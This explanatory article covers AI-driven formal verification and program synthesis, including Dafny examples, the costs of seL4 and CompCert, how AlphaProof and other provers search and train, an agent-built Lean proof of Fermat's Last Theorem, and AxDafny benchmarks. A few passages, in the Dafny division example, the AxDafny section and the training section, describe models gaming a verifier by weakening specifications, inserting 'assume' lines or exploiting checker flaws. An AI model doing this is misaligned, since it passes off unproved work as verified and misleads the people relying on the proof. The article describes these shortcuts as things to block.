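# Automating formal verification and program synthesis with AI, and how quickly the tools could mature

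## What does it mean to verify a program, and why has it cost so much?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets its specification, with a machine checking every step of the proof. The specification is a precise logical statement of what the program must do and under which assumptions. Researchers have worked on formal verification since the 1960s and have applied it to operating system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. Until the mid-2020s, though, specialists wrote most of the difficult proofs by hand, and most software went unverified. AI systems now write many of these proofs, and often the programs too.

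### The largest number in a list

Suppose someone needs a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the largest. Here is one in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures m in xs
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |xs| ==> xs[k] <= m
{
  m := xs[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= n <= |xs|
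    invariant m in xs
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> xs[k] <= m
  {
    if xs[n] > m { m := xs[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The specification is the three lines under the function's name. The `requires` line is a precondition, an assumption about the input. Here, the list must not be empty, because an empty list has no largest number. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must be true of the result. The first says that `m` is one of the numbers in the list, and the second says that no number in the list is greater than `m`. Together they allow only one answer, because if two numbers both met them, each would be in the list and so neither could be greater than the other. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a Dafny program for the same task, includes a lemma that the answer is unique.

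Both postconditions are necessary. A University of Utah example of the same function has only the second one, which a function that returned the largest number plus one would satisfy. A mismatch between what the formal specification requires and what people wanted is usually called the specification gap. In *Getting Started with Dafny*, Koenig and Leino use "correct" for code that has no runtime errors and does what the programmer intended. A proof can show that code does what the programmer intended only if the specification captures that intention.

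The code takes the first number as the largest so far, goes through the rest, and replaces `m` whenever it finds a larger one. The `invariant` lines do not run. They state loop invariants, which are statements that hold before the loop starts and after each pass through it, and the proof depends on them. The important one is that `m` is at least as large as each of the first `n` numbers. At the start `n` is 1 and `m` is the first number, so this is true. Suppose it is true before some pass. If the next number is no larger than `m`, then `m` is still at least as large as every number so far. If the next number is larger, it becomes the new `m` and is larger than all the numbers before it. So the invariant still holds after the pass. Each pass raises `n` by one, so the loop must stop, and when it does, `n` equals the length of the list and the invariant is the same statement as the postcondition.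 This is mathematical induction, so the proof covers lists of every length.

A tester would instead run the function on a few lists, say 3, 1, 2 and then just 5, and compare the answers with the right ones. Suppose the programmer had started `m` at 0 and then gone through the whole list. Every test with a positive number in it would still pass. The list −4, −7 would give 0, which is wrong, but a tester would find this only by trying an all-negative list. Dafny rejects this version because 0 might not be in the list, so the invariant `m in xs` can fail before the first pass. Testing every input is infeasible even for short lists, since there are 2³²⁰ lists of ten 32-bit integers.

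Testing does have one advantage over proof. It runs the compiled program on a real machine, while a proof is about a mathematical model of the language, in which a Dafny `int` can grow without limit. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean, including the definitions, the model of the machine, the checker and the compiler. The proof assumes the compiler is correct, so a test can catch a compiler bug that the proof misses.

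### Two families of tools

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of verified algorithms, divides a verified program into its specification, its implementation and its "proof artifacts", text that never runs and exists only to make the proof succeed. How much of that text a person has to write depends on the kind of tool.

Dafny and Verus are automated program verifiers; Verus works on programs written in Rust. They turn annotated code into logical conditions and pass these to an SMT solver, a program that can determine, for many kinds of logical formula, whether any values make the formula true. One condition for the loop above is roughly that if `m` is at least as large as each of the first `n` numbers, and the next number is larger than `m`, then the next number is at least as large as each of the first `n`+1. The solver looks for values that would make this false, and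 if it establishes that there are none, the condition holds. The programmer has to write only the three invariant lines, not the induction itself.

A solver can fail to verify a correct program. The Dafny project gives the example of an integer square root function that counts `r` up from 0 while (r+1)² ≤ N. The specification requires r² ≤ N < (r+1)². Both the code and the specification are right, but Dafny cannot verify the function, because after a loop the verifier can use only the loop's exit condition and its invariants. The exit condition gives N < (r+1)², but the user has to add r² ≤ N as an invariant. Verification would also have failed if the program or the specification were wrong, so the user first has to work out whether the problem is the program, the specification or a missing invariant.

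Some of the hints that solvers need are odd. In the Utah file, one proof succeeds only after the programmer adds an assertion that mentions a particular element of an array, which directs the solver to the right case. Zhao and colleagues note that the solver can also run forever or return "unknown". In Verus, Rust programs use machine-sized integers and proofs use mathematical ones, so the programmer has to write many of the conversions between them. A missing conversion can make a proof fail even when its logic is sound.

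The other family is the proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. The user states a theorem and writes a proof of it, usually as a script of commands called tactics. One tactic might start an induction on the length of the list, another might simplify the goal using a definition, and each leaves whatever remains to be proved. The assistant builds a full formal proof from the script, and a small core program, the kernel, checks it against the rules of logic. Since the kernel alone decides whether to accept a proof, nobody has to trust the tactics or the script's author, human or machine. The kernel could still have a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of something false, but a small kernel leaves less room for one. Users of an automated verifier have to trust more, since an error in the solver or in the translation from code to conditions could also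 let it accept something false.

Proof assistants require much more work. Zhao and colleagues show the same short search function verified in Dafny and in Lean, a proof assistant. Three invariants and one assertion are enough in Dafny, while the Lean proof has to treat each branch of the program separately and spell out why the result follows from the sorted order of the list. But proof assistants are more expressive, so their users can prove, for example, that a compiler preserves the meaning of every program it translates.

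So far, the proof has been written for an existing program. Program synthesis produces the program automatically, from a specification or some other statement of intent. For the largest-number function, a synthesis tool would receive the first four lines and produce everything between the outer braces. In verified program synthesis, which recent papers also call vericoding, the tool must also produce a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification. Many different programs can usually meet the same specification. For example, a function that sorted the whole list and returned the last element would also meet this one, but it would run more slowly. Zhao and colleagues ran into this problem with sorting, where bubble sort and merge sort satisfy the same specification, so they added a separate check that each program uses the requested algorithm.

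### Why no tool can verify everything

No tool can take any program with any specification and always determine correctly whether the program meets it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops, and a universal verifier could be used to do exactly that. Take any program P, and put the largest-number function after it, so that the function starts only once P has finished. The combination always returns the right answer if and only if P stops, so a verifier that could judge every such combination could also determine whether every P stops. Turing's result rules out a single procedure for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), which follows the story from David Hilbert's hopes for a mechanical procedure in the 1920s to present-day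 proof assistants, stresses how much software people can verify within this limit. The programs that people write are also far from arbitrary. Somebody usually had a reason to think that the loop would stop and the answer would be right, and the proof is largely that reason in full detail. In practice, the limit means that the automation gives up on some correct programs, and somebody then has to supply the missing step.

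### What seL4 and CompCert cost

For large programs, supplying the missing steps took years. The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware and keeps all other programs apart. Its developers completed the first proof of correctness in 2009, using Isabelle. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, lists 8,700 lines of C for the kernel and 200,000 lines for the proof, or about 3,500 printed pages. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. It left out the kernel's startup code and another 600 lines written in assembly language.

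Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break the effort down as follows.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the executable specification meets the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C code meets the executable specification | 3 |

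The rows after the first add up to 20.5 person-years, the source of the familiar figure of 20. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) gives 11 for the same proof because he leaves out the reusable tools. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second, similar kernel and its proof would take 8 person-years.

The two specifications in the table describe the kernel at different levels of detail. The abstract one, for instance, lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run, while the executable one fixes the rule for choosing. The proof then shows that the level above the C code allows everything the code does. Less than half of the labour went into this matching. In the first and larger stage, 80% of the effort went into invariants, which work like the one in the largest-number loop but concern the whole kernel. One of them, roughly, is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object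 of the right type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, many of them interrelated, and every kernel operation had to preserve them.

This also made some changes very laborious. A new system call that only bundled existing ones took a day to design and build, and less than a quarter of a person-month to re-verify. But when the developers added a quicker way for one program to answer another's request, they changed less than 5% of the code and broke several invariants, and the repair took about a person-year. According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Splitting a system into modules reduces that effort in principle, but the parts of a minimal kernel depend on each other too heavily to be separated this way.

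Testing and use in student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification got going, and verification found another 144. Most were simple slips. For example, the code in one place compared a value from the interrupt controller with the wrong "nothing here" marker, though the rest of the kernel used the right one.

Proofs like the first one for seL4 assume that the compiler is correct, but compilers sometimes turn correct source code into wrong machine code without warning. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, addresses this weakness. In *CompCert*, Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) state the theorem that if the compiler finishes without reporting an error, the compiled program's observable behaviour is one the source program allowed. The exception is source code with undefined behaviour, such as writing past the end of an array, where the C standard permits anything.

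An early version of CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The compiler made up 14% of those lines and the proof of correctness 76%, so each line of compiler needed more than five lines of proof. By 2016 Leroy and colleagues put the totals at 100,000 lines and 6 person-years. Independent testing suggests that the proof prevented bugs. By 2011 testers had fed randomly generated C programs to eleven compilers and found bugs in all of them. The errors that made CompCert generate wrong code were in a part that the proof did not yet cover. The testers also found that its model of the processor lacked a limit on the size of one number. But after about six years of processor time, they had found no errors in CompCert's optimizing stages, while they had found such errors in every other compiler.

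Whether this is expensive depends on the comparison. Klein and colleagues calculate that seL4 cost $362 per line of code, including both the kernel and its proof. The industry's rule of thumb for conventional certification at a high security level is $1,000 per line, for a weaker guarantee. (The team's 2009 paper gave the industry figure as $10,000, a typo that the 2014 paper corrects.) So proof was already competitive for buyers who had to pay for certification anyway.

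Hardly any software is in that position. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, converts the seL4 figures into 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for every line of C, and argues that for most systems the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of the proofs that would have removed them. He suggests this is partly because users, rather than developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. Developers who wanted such proofs would also have had trouble hiring people to write them. Kleppmann's estimate, which he calls a wild guess, is that a few hundred people in the world knew how.

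## How does an AI system find a formal proof?

Because the kernel checks every proof, an AI system can propose many candidates and keep whichever one passes. For a hard theorem, hardly any candidate passes, so the methods differ mainly in how they make a passing candidate more likely. Some systems build a proof one step at a time, some write a whole proof and repair it, and many also split a hard theorem into lemmas, which are smaller statements that together imply it. All of these systems use models trained on proofs that the kernel has already accepted.

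### Searching one step at a time

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, builds proofs step by step. Together with a separate program for geometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The score was at silver-medal level, and was the first by an AI system to reach medal level. Later systems have done better, but *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's search in unusual detail.

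For example, a Lean proof that n(n+1) is even for every whole number n starts in a state with the assumption that n is a whole number and the goal that n(n+1) is even. One tactic splits the proof into a case where n is even and a case where n is odd. Another starts an induction, and a third tries to simplify the goal and fails. Every tactic that succeeds leads to a new state with its own possible tactics, so the possibilities form a tree. With 30 plausible tactics at each step, there are about 590 trillion sequences of ten.

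AlphaProof decides where to look with a neural network of 3 billion parameters, which reads the state and produces two outputs. The policy gives probabilities for the tactics to try next. The value estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. At each state, the search follows the tactic a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Q(a) comes from the value estimates. It is 1 if a single tactic is expected to finish the proof, and it shrinks by a constant factor for each further tactic the proof is expected to need. P(a) is the policy's probability for tactic a, with some adjustment. N is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from this state, n(a) is the number of times it has tried a, and c sets how much the search explores.

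Suppose c is 1 and N is 16. The search has tried the induction 12 times, with P = 0.6 and Q = 0.2, and the split into even and odd 4 times, with P = 0.3 and Q = 0.3. The induction scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 4/13, or about 0.38. The split scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 4/5, or 0.54, so the search tries the split next, although the policy gave the induction a higher probability. When the search reaches a new state, it samples tactics from the policy, Lean runs them, and the value estimate for that state updates the scores along the path that led there.

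The split leaves two goals, and both need proofs. AlphaProof works first on the one that looks harder, because the split is useless if either goal can't be proved. A theorem prover has no opponent, so it never has to commit to a move as a chess program does. AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any state in it.

Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, uses a similar search with a much larger model, which has over 200 billion parameters. According to *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025), the model reasons in ordinary language before it proposes each tactic. The search can also try to prove the negation of any goal. If it proves the negation, the goal is false and that branch cannot lead to a proof.

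### Writing the whole proof and repairing it

A language model can instead write the entire proof at once and run the checker on the result. If the proof fails, Lean's error messages show where, and the model can revise it. For example, an AI agent working on Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 got the error "Ambiguous term" on several lines of a file. It worked out that Mathlib, Lean's main library of formalized mathematics, uses the name Gamma for two different things. The file allowed the short name to refer to either one, so the fix was to write the full name.

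ByteDance's Seed-Prover writes and repairs whole proofs. It and Aristotle both reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad, with Aristotle solving five of the six problems. According to the Harmonic Team, the lead on other benchmarks had gone back and forth between the two approaches over the preceding two years.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025, also writes whole proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using the model on 244 competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem. When the model wrote Lean code straight away, it solved 73.8%. When it first reasoned in ordinary language, it solved 82.4%, but it wrote about nine times as much text.

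### Lemmas, and the arithmetic of retries

For harder theorems, Ren and colleagues used two models. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, outlined the proof in Lean as a series of intermediate claims, each with the placeholder `sorry` where its proof should go. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters then tried to prove the claims one by one, using the earlier ones as assumptions. Once it had proved them all, their proofs were combined automatically into a proof of the theorem.

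A simple calculation shows why this helps so much. Suppose a theorem splits into ten lemmas, and a model proves each of them in 5% of its attempts. If the model makes 64 independent attempts at each lemma, all 64 fail with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. It therefore proves any given lemma about 96% of the time, and all ten about 68% of the time (0.9625¹⁰ ≈ 0.68). A single unchecked pass through all ten would be right with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

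Retries help only because the checker can identify a correct proof. Without it, the model would have 64 candidate proofs of each lemma but no reliable way to choose a correct one, and a random pick would still be right 5% of the time. Checking each lemma separately also reduces the number of attempts needed. If the checker could check only complete proofs, and each attempt started afresh, the model would need about 10 trillion attempts on average. With separate checks and no limit on retries, it needs an average of 20 per lemma, or 200 in all.

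The weak point is the assumption that every lemma has a 5% chance. Ren and colleagues report how many of the 244 problems their largest model solved as it made more attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Share solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% |
| 32 | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 88.9% |

After 8,192 attempts each, 27 problems were still unsolved, even though five attempts would have been enough for 99% of problems if every problem had the same 61.9% chance per attempt. A problem with even a 0.1% chance per attempt would almost certainly have been solved within 8,192 attempts, so the chance must have been lower for most of those 27. Retries can turn a small chance into a large one, but they do little when the model is missing an idea the proof needs, and then either the lemmas or the model has to change.

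Choosing lemmas well is therefore much of the problem. The lemmas must be true, they must together imply the theorem, and the prover must be able to prove each one. Lean can confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem before anyone has proved them, by checking a proof that assumes them. The system can rule out a false lemma by disproving it. But it can't determine in advance whether the prover will be able to prove a lemma, so it has to try.

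Aristotle looks for a formal proof in a loop. Its language model writes an informal proof, restructures it as a series of lemmas with very short proofs, and translates their statements into Lean. The model uses Lean's error messages to correct the translations, and then the search tries to prove the lemmas and the theorem. If the theorem is still unproved, the model receives the list of lemmas, each marked as proved or unproved, and writes new ones. Its instructions mention two possible causes of failure, a wrong strategy or a right one whose steps are too large.

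The informal proof does not have to be correct for this to work. On one of the 2025 Olympiad problems, the informal argument confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. The Harmonic Team report that Aristotle repaired the error while formalizing the argument and kept its main ideas. Some useful steps also relied on concepts that the problem did not mention. For a question about a function f on the positive whole numbers, Aristotle defined the set of primes p for which f(p) is greater than 1 and used it in several lemmas.

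### Training on what the checker accepts

These systems improve through reinforcement learning: a model makes attempts, each attempt earns a number called a reward, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. When the reward comes from an automatic checker, researchers speak of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The quantity to maximize is

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x is a theorem from the training set, and y is a proof that the model writes for it. The reward R(x, y) is 1 if Lean accepts y as a proof of x and 0 otherwise. E is the average over theorems and attempts, so J(θ) is the share of attempts that succeed. Training moves the parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, which is

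∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

with π(y | x) the probability that the model writes y when given x. In this basic form, each accepted proof pushes the parameters towards making that proof more likely, and a rejected one contributes nothing.

DeepSeek's version compares attempts at the same theorem. In each round, the model makes 32 attempts at each of 256 theorems. An attempt's weight is its reward minus the average reward for the 32 attempts at that theorem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If 2 of the 32 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. So training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a success on an easy theorem.

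AlphaProof learns only from successful searches. It trains its policy to predict the tactics in accepted proofs and its value estimate to predict how many tactics remained. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. Hubert and colleagues found that after training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions could not solve that many even with far more steps.

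Lean can check a proof of any statement written in its language, even one that nobody has proved before, without a person reading it. Training can use the result as a reward, which is reliable only as long as the checker has no flaw that a model could exploit. The same kind of reward works for verified programs. Most kinds of reasoning have no comparable source of rewards. For mathematics in ordinary language, a trainer can compare final answers with known ones, but a wrong argument sometimes reaches the right answer, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. Another model can grade the argument, but it makes mistakes, and training will favour whatever arguments it wrongly accepts.

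### What a model can learn when almost every attempt fails

Even with an exact reward, the model learns nothing from a theorem when all 32 attempts fail, because every weight is zero. This happens about 19% of the time for a theorem that the model proves in 5% of attempts, and about 97% of the time for one that it proves in 0.1% of attempts. Lean rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects nonsense, so the reward alone doesn't show whether the model is getting closer.

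Go programs also have exact rewards, and they get an opponent of their own strength by playing against themselves. A theorem prover has no such opponent, so it needs a supply of problems at the right level. People had written far too few in Lean, so DeepMind trained a language model to translate problems from ordinary language. It turned about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each problem. This took the equivalent of one Google AI chip running for roughly 100,000 days, compared with about 80,000 days for the main reinforcement learning.

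Many of the translations were wrong. On a test set of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator's first answer was right 60% of the time. But a wrong translation is still a precise statement, so AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it and learn from success at either. Disproving statements also helped in the contest. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, another model guessed 500 answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted 99% of the wrong ones for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest problem.

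AlphaProof's training also prioritized new problems and those the system had solved on some recent attempts but not others. Problems it always or never solved got lower priority, though each failure increased the amount of search for the next attempt. DeepSeek likewise restricted this stage of training to theorems that were hard but achievable for its model.

A system can train on easier problems taken from parts of hard ones. If Aristotle proves a goal in the middle of a search, it can train on that goal as a separate theorem. DeepSeek turned the claims in its outlines into separate training problems, both with and without the earlier claims as assumptions. For each of the hardest problems, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on those before returning to the original. This took two to three days for each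 of the three problems AlphaProof solved at the 2024 Olympiad. On a larger set of past Olympiad problems, it solved 33.2% with 2 minutes of search on one chip, 43.7% with 12 hours, and 58.3% with training on variants.

Ren and colleagues noticed that their model often planned a set of lemmas and then wrote a proof that ignored them. Lean doesn't check a proof's structure, so they added a separate penalty for this early in training. They report that the penalty improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

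An exact checker makes proof unusually suitable for training, but only if there is also a good supply of problems. AlphaProof's results are consistent with this. Even after training on variants, it solved 75.7% of the past Olympiad problems in number theory but 20.3% of those in combinatorics, where the translator had also done worst. Combinatorics may be harder for such systems, so the poor translations are at most part of the explanation.

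### Fermat's Last Theorem

By 2026, general-purpose models could do work that once required specialized provers. The largest example is the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that rely on a great deal of earlier mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project to formalize a proof. In its funding period, from 2024 to 2029, it aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

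Several dozen agents running Anthropic's AI model Claude finished a full proof in 11 days, from August 7 to 17. They produced about 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems, or roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem, including failed attempts. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and sometimes commented on priorities, as in "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", but wrote no other Lean and none of the mathematics. The agents followed a published proof, a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so they had to find the detailed steps but not the overall strategy. They also adapted 106 files from earlier formalization projects. In other projects, AI systems have proved theorems that were still open.

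The first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from a Columbia University laboratory, attributes this to lost dependencies and duplicated work. These attempts produced about 7% of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with the obvious way to divide such a project, which is to have agents fill in the `sorry` placeholders in a shared set of files. When an agent changes one file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Agents who edit the same files also interfere with each other. Earlier projects sent all changes through a single queue, which became the bottleneck.

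Prove2Me, the platform that Chen and colleagues built, stores each statement separately from its proofs. Nobody can change a statement after publication. An agent can prove it, disprove it, or submit a proof that relies on other statements, some of which may still be open. Lean checks that proof using the statements alone, so the agents working on the lemmas do not have to wait for each other. The statements form a graph, with each statement linked to the ones its proof needs. Agents could see from the graph which statements were still open and which of them mattered for the goal, so they no longer had to keep the state of the whole project in memory. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, which let agents search for results they could reuse.

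Anthropic credits the switch to Prove2Me with the success. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and the software that ran the agents also changed, so it is hard to tell how much the platform contributed. But the explanation fits how the first attempts failed.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the record of the run, also shows how hard it is to predict how long a proof will take. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, and they finished it that evening. Another step, estimated at weeks, took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. The agents also underestimated some work. One had put a lemma down as a few days' work, and another noticed that it depended on a theorem that was expected to take months.

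Agents usually reviewed each other's statements before starting on a proof. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. The false lemma could have wasted a lot of work, but it could not have made the final proof wrong, because Lean would have rejected any attempt to prove it.

At 10 p.m. on August 17, an agent proved the last open statement. Everything that depended on it, including two of the deepest parts of the argument, was completed within seconds, and the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. But Prove2Me had checked each proof only against the statements it used. Such checks could in principle all succeed even if the argument were circular, with two lemmas each relying on the other. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems, then built them as a single project,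 which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem was the intended one, and a second, independently written kernel accepted the whole proof.

The proof is correct but makes a poor library. It establishes several famous theorems only in the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents proved each statement in isolation, which let dozens of them work in parallel but also made the proof longer and harder to maintain. As a result, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

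Smaller projects need far fewer resources. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents finished in three days.

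## How does an AI system write a program together with its proof?

A system that writes verified software starts with a specification and has to find both a program and a proof that the program meets it, whereas a theorem prover starts with a fixed statement and only has to find a proof. The choice of program matters because two programs that always give the same answer can need very different proofs.

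### Synthesis before language models

Early researchers tried to extract programs from proofs. In 1969, Cordell Green used a theorem prover to show that for every input there is an output that meets the specification. If such a proof is constructive, meaning that it shows how to find the output, it contains a program. In 1980, Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger developed this idea into a more complete method, in which a proof by cases produces an if-statement and a proof by induction produces a recursive function, which calls itself on smaller inputs. The resulting program doesn't need separate verification because the proof already shows that it meets the specification.

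Counterexample-guided synthesis, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced in 2006, guesses the program instead. The tool keeps a collection of inputs, empty at first, and repeats three steps:

1. Guess a program that gives correct results on every input in the collection.
2. Have a verifier look for any input on which the program violates the specification. If there is none, stop.
3. Add the failing input to the collection and return to step 1.

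Suppose the task is to find the larger of two whole numbers x and y, and programs may use only x, y, addition and if-statements. A tool that tries short programs first might go through these rounds:

| Round | Guess | Failing input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x = 0, y = 1 |
| 2 | y | x = 1, y = 0 |
| 3 | x + y | x = 1, y = 1 |
| 4 | if x > y then x else y | none |

Each failing input rules out many other wrong programs too, so a few inputs are often enough.

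Both approaches worked only for small programs, because the numbers of possible programs and proofs grow exponentially with length. Users of Solar-Lezama's tool therefore wrote most of the program themselves and left small holes for it to fill. In the deductive approach, the prover had to find the right statement to prove by induction for a loop or a recursive function. Somebody also had to write the specification in the verifier's own logic. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* that this is still true of more recent deductive systems, such as Fiat, which refines specifications into programs inside Rocq.

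Most current systems still guess a program, check it, and use any failure to guide the next guess. Language models have mainly changed how the systems guess, and the check has stayed the same. A model trained on a lot of code can write fifty plausible lines at once, along with plausible invariants, without first trying all the shorter programs. It can also use error messages and work from a description in ordinary language.

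### An invariant that is too weak

Suppose a system has to divide a by b using repeated subtraction, and this is its first attempt in Dafny:

```
method Divide(a: int, b: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires a >= 0 && b > 0
  ensures a == q * b + r
  ensures 0 <= r < b
{
  q, r := 0, a;
  while r >= b
    invariant a == q * b + r
  {
    q, r := q + 1, r - b;
  }
}
```

The loop subtracts b from r until r is less than b, and q counts the subtractions. The invariant is true at the start, when q is 0 and r is a. Each pass adds b to q·b and subtracts b from r, so their sum stays equal to a. After the loop, the invariant and the exit condition, r < b, prove every part of the specification except that r is at least 0, so Dafny reports that this postcondition might not hold.

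The program is correct, but the invariant is too weak. Take a = 7 and b = 3. The values q = 3 and r = −2 satisfy both the invariant and the exit condition, since 3·3 − 2 = 7. The loop never reaches them, because it stops at q = 2 and r = 1, but the verifier can't tell this from the invariant. The repair is to add a second one:

```
    invariant 0 <= r
```

This is true at the start because a is at least 0. It stays true because the loop subtracts b only when r is at least b. With both invariants, the postconditions follow.

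So far the argument has not used the assumption that b is greater than 0. If b were 0, both invariants would still hold, but the loop would subtract 0 forever and the program would never return. Dafny also requires a proof that the loop stops, which needs a quantity that falls with every pass and cannot fall forever. Here r works because it never goes below 0 and each pass lowers it by b, which is positive.

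There are also bad ways to make the error go away. A model could delete `0 <=` from the specification, or add the line `assume r >= 0`, which Dafny would accept without proof. Any system that lets a model edit the file has to block these shortcuts.

### Repairing from the verifier's messages

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model writes a complete Dafny file and repairs it after failures, with up to 20 attempts in total. A simple program first checks that the original preconditions and postconditions are all still there and that the file contains no `assume` or similar bypass. Dafny then tries to verify the file. If verification succeeds, a second language model looks for subtler cheating, such as a rewritten definition that makes the specification trivially true. After a failure, the first model receives its previous attempt and the error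 messages in full, along with a notebook of lessons from earlier attempts.

DafnyBench provides the code and specification for 782 programs, and the model only has to restore the missing invariants and assertions. AxDafny succeeded on 92.7% of the programs using Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 68.5% for a single attempt by the model. The best earlier system reached 86.2% with a hand-picked library of proof hints and 76.2% without it.

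Writing a program together with its proof is harder than writing the proof alone. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny specifications to create the LCB-Pro-Dafny benchmark, then used it to compare AxDafny with a single attempt by GPT-5.5.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.5, one attempt | AxDafny, up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13% | 75% |
| Medium | 14% | 52% |
| Hard | 4% | 28% |
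| All | 11.6% | 56.4% |

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the feedback, since 20 independent attempts would also have solved more problems than one. AxDafny made most of its improvement on DafnyBench in the first five attempts, but on the new benchmark it kept improving with later attempts.

Many of the verified programs were too slow to be useful. When Breen and colleagues ran them on the competition's original tests, 32 of the 75 verified easy programs passed, but only 6 of the 52 medium ones did. All the failures were due to time or memory limits, not wrong answers. The translation from Dafny to Python was part of the cause, but the specifications also set no requirements for speed, so the model could write slow programs that were easy to verify. For example, division by repeated subtraction takes a trillion passes to divide a trillion by 1.

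### Does a more elaborate search help?

The loop can also be very effective in Lean. In his MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested models on 423 tasks that required both code and proof. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them when it had five attempts, no separate reasoning, and only its latest failed file and the errors to work from. When Yao let it reason, keep the whole conversation and search Mathlib for useful lemmas, it solved 60.3% with ten model calls and 95.0% with fifty. Yao made these three changes together, so how much each contributed is unclear. The tasks may also have been in the model's later training data.

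An agent that keeps its whole conversation could get stuck on its first idea. Yao suspected this from GPT-5.4's results on 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers. The model solved 20 in the first 20 calls and another 22 in the next ten, as if it had changed its approach. A tree search should help, because it can abandon one approach and try another. Yao built two versions, in which a parent agent chose strategies and other agents carried them out.

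The first version started each branch from a partial proof and solved 67.8% of the 423 tasks within 50 calls, far fewer than the plain agent. The new agents received the partial proof but not the library searches behind it, so they spent their few turns searching again. They made 11.5 searches for every proof they submitted, compared with 5.3 for the plain agent in its first ten calls. The second version allowed a branch to start from another agent's entire conversation, and its final form solved 88.2%.

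That is still less than 95.0%, but the tree search did better than the plain agent on the 62 hardest tasks when the token budget was small. At about 100,000 tokens per task, it had solved about half of them, while the plain agent had solved about a third. The plain agent overtook it at around 120,000 tokens and finished with 87.1%, compared with 72.6% for the tree search. According to Yao, this is because the parent agent helps find a workable strategy sooner, but its decisions interrupt the long refinement that the hardest proofs need.

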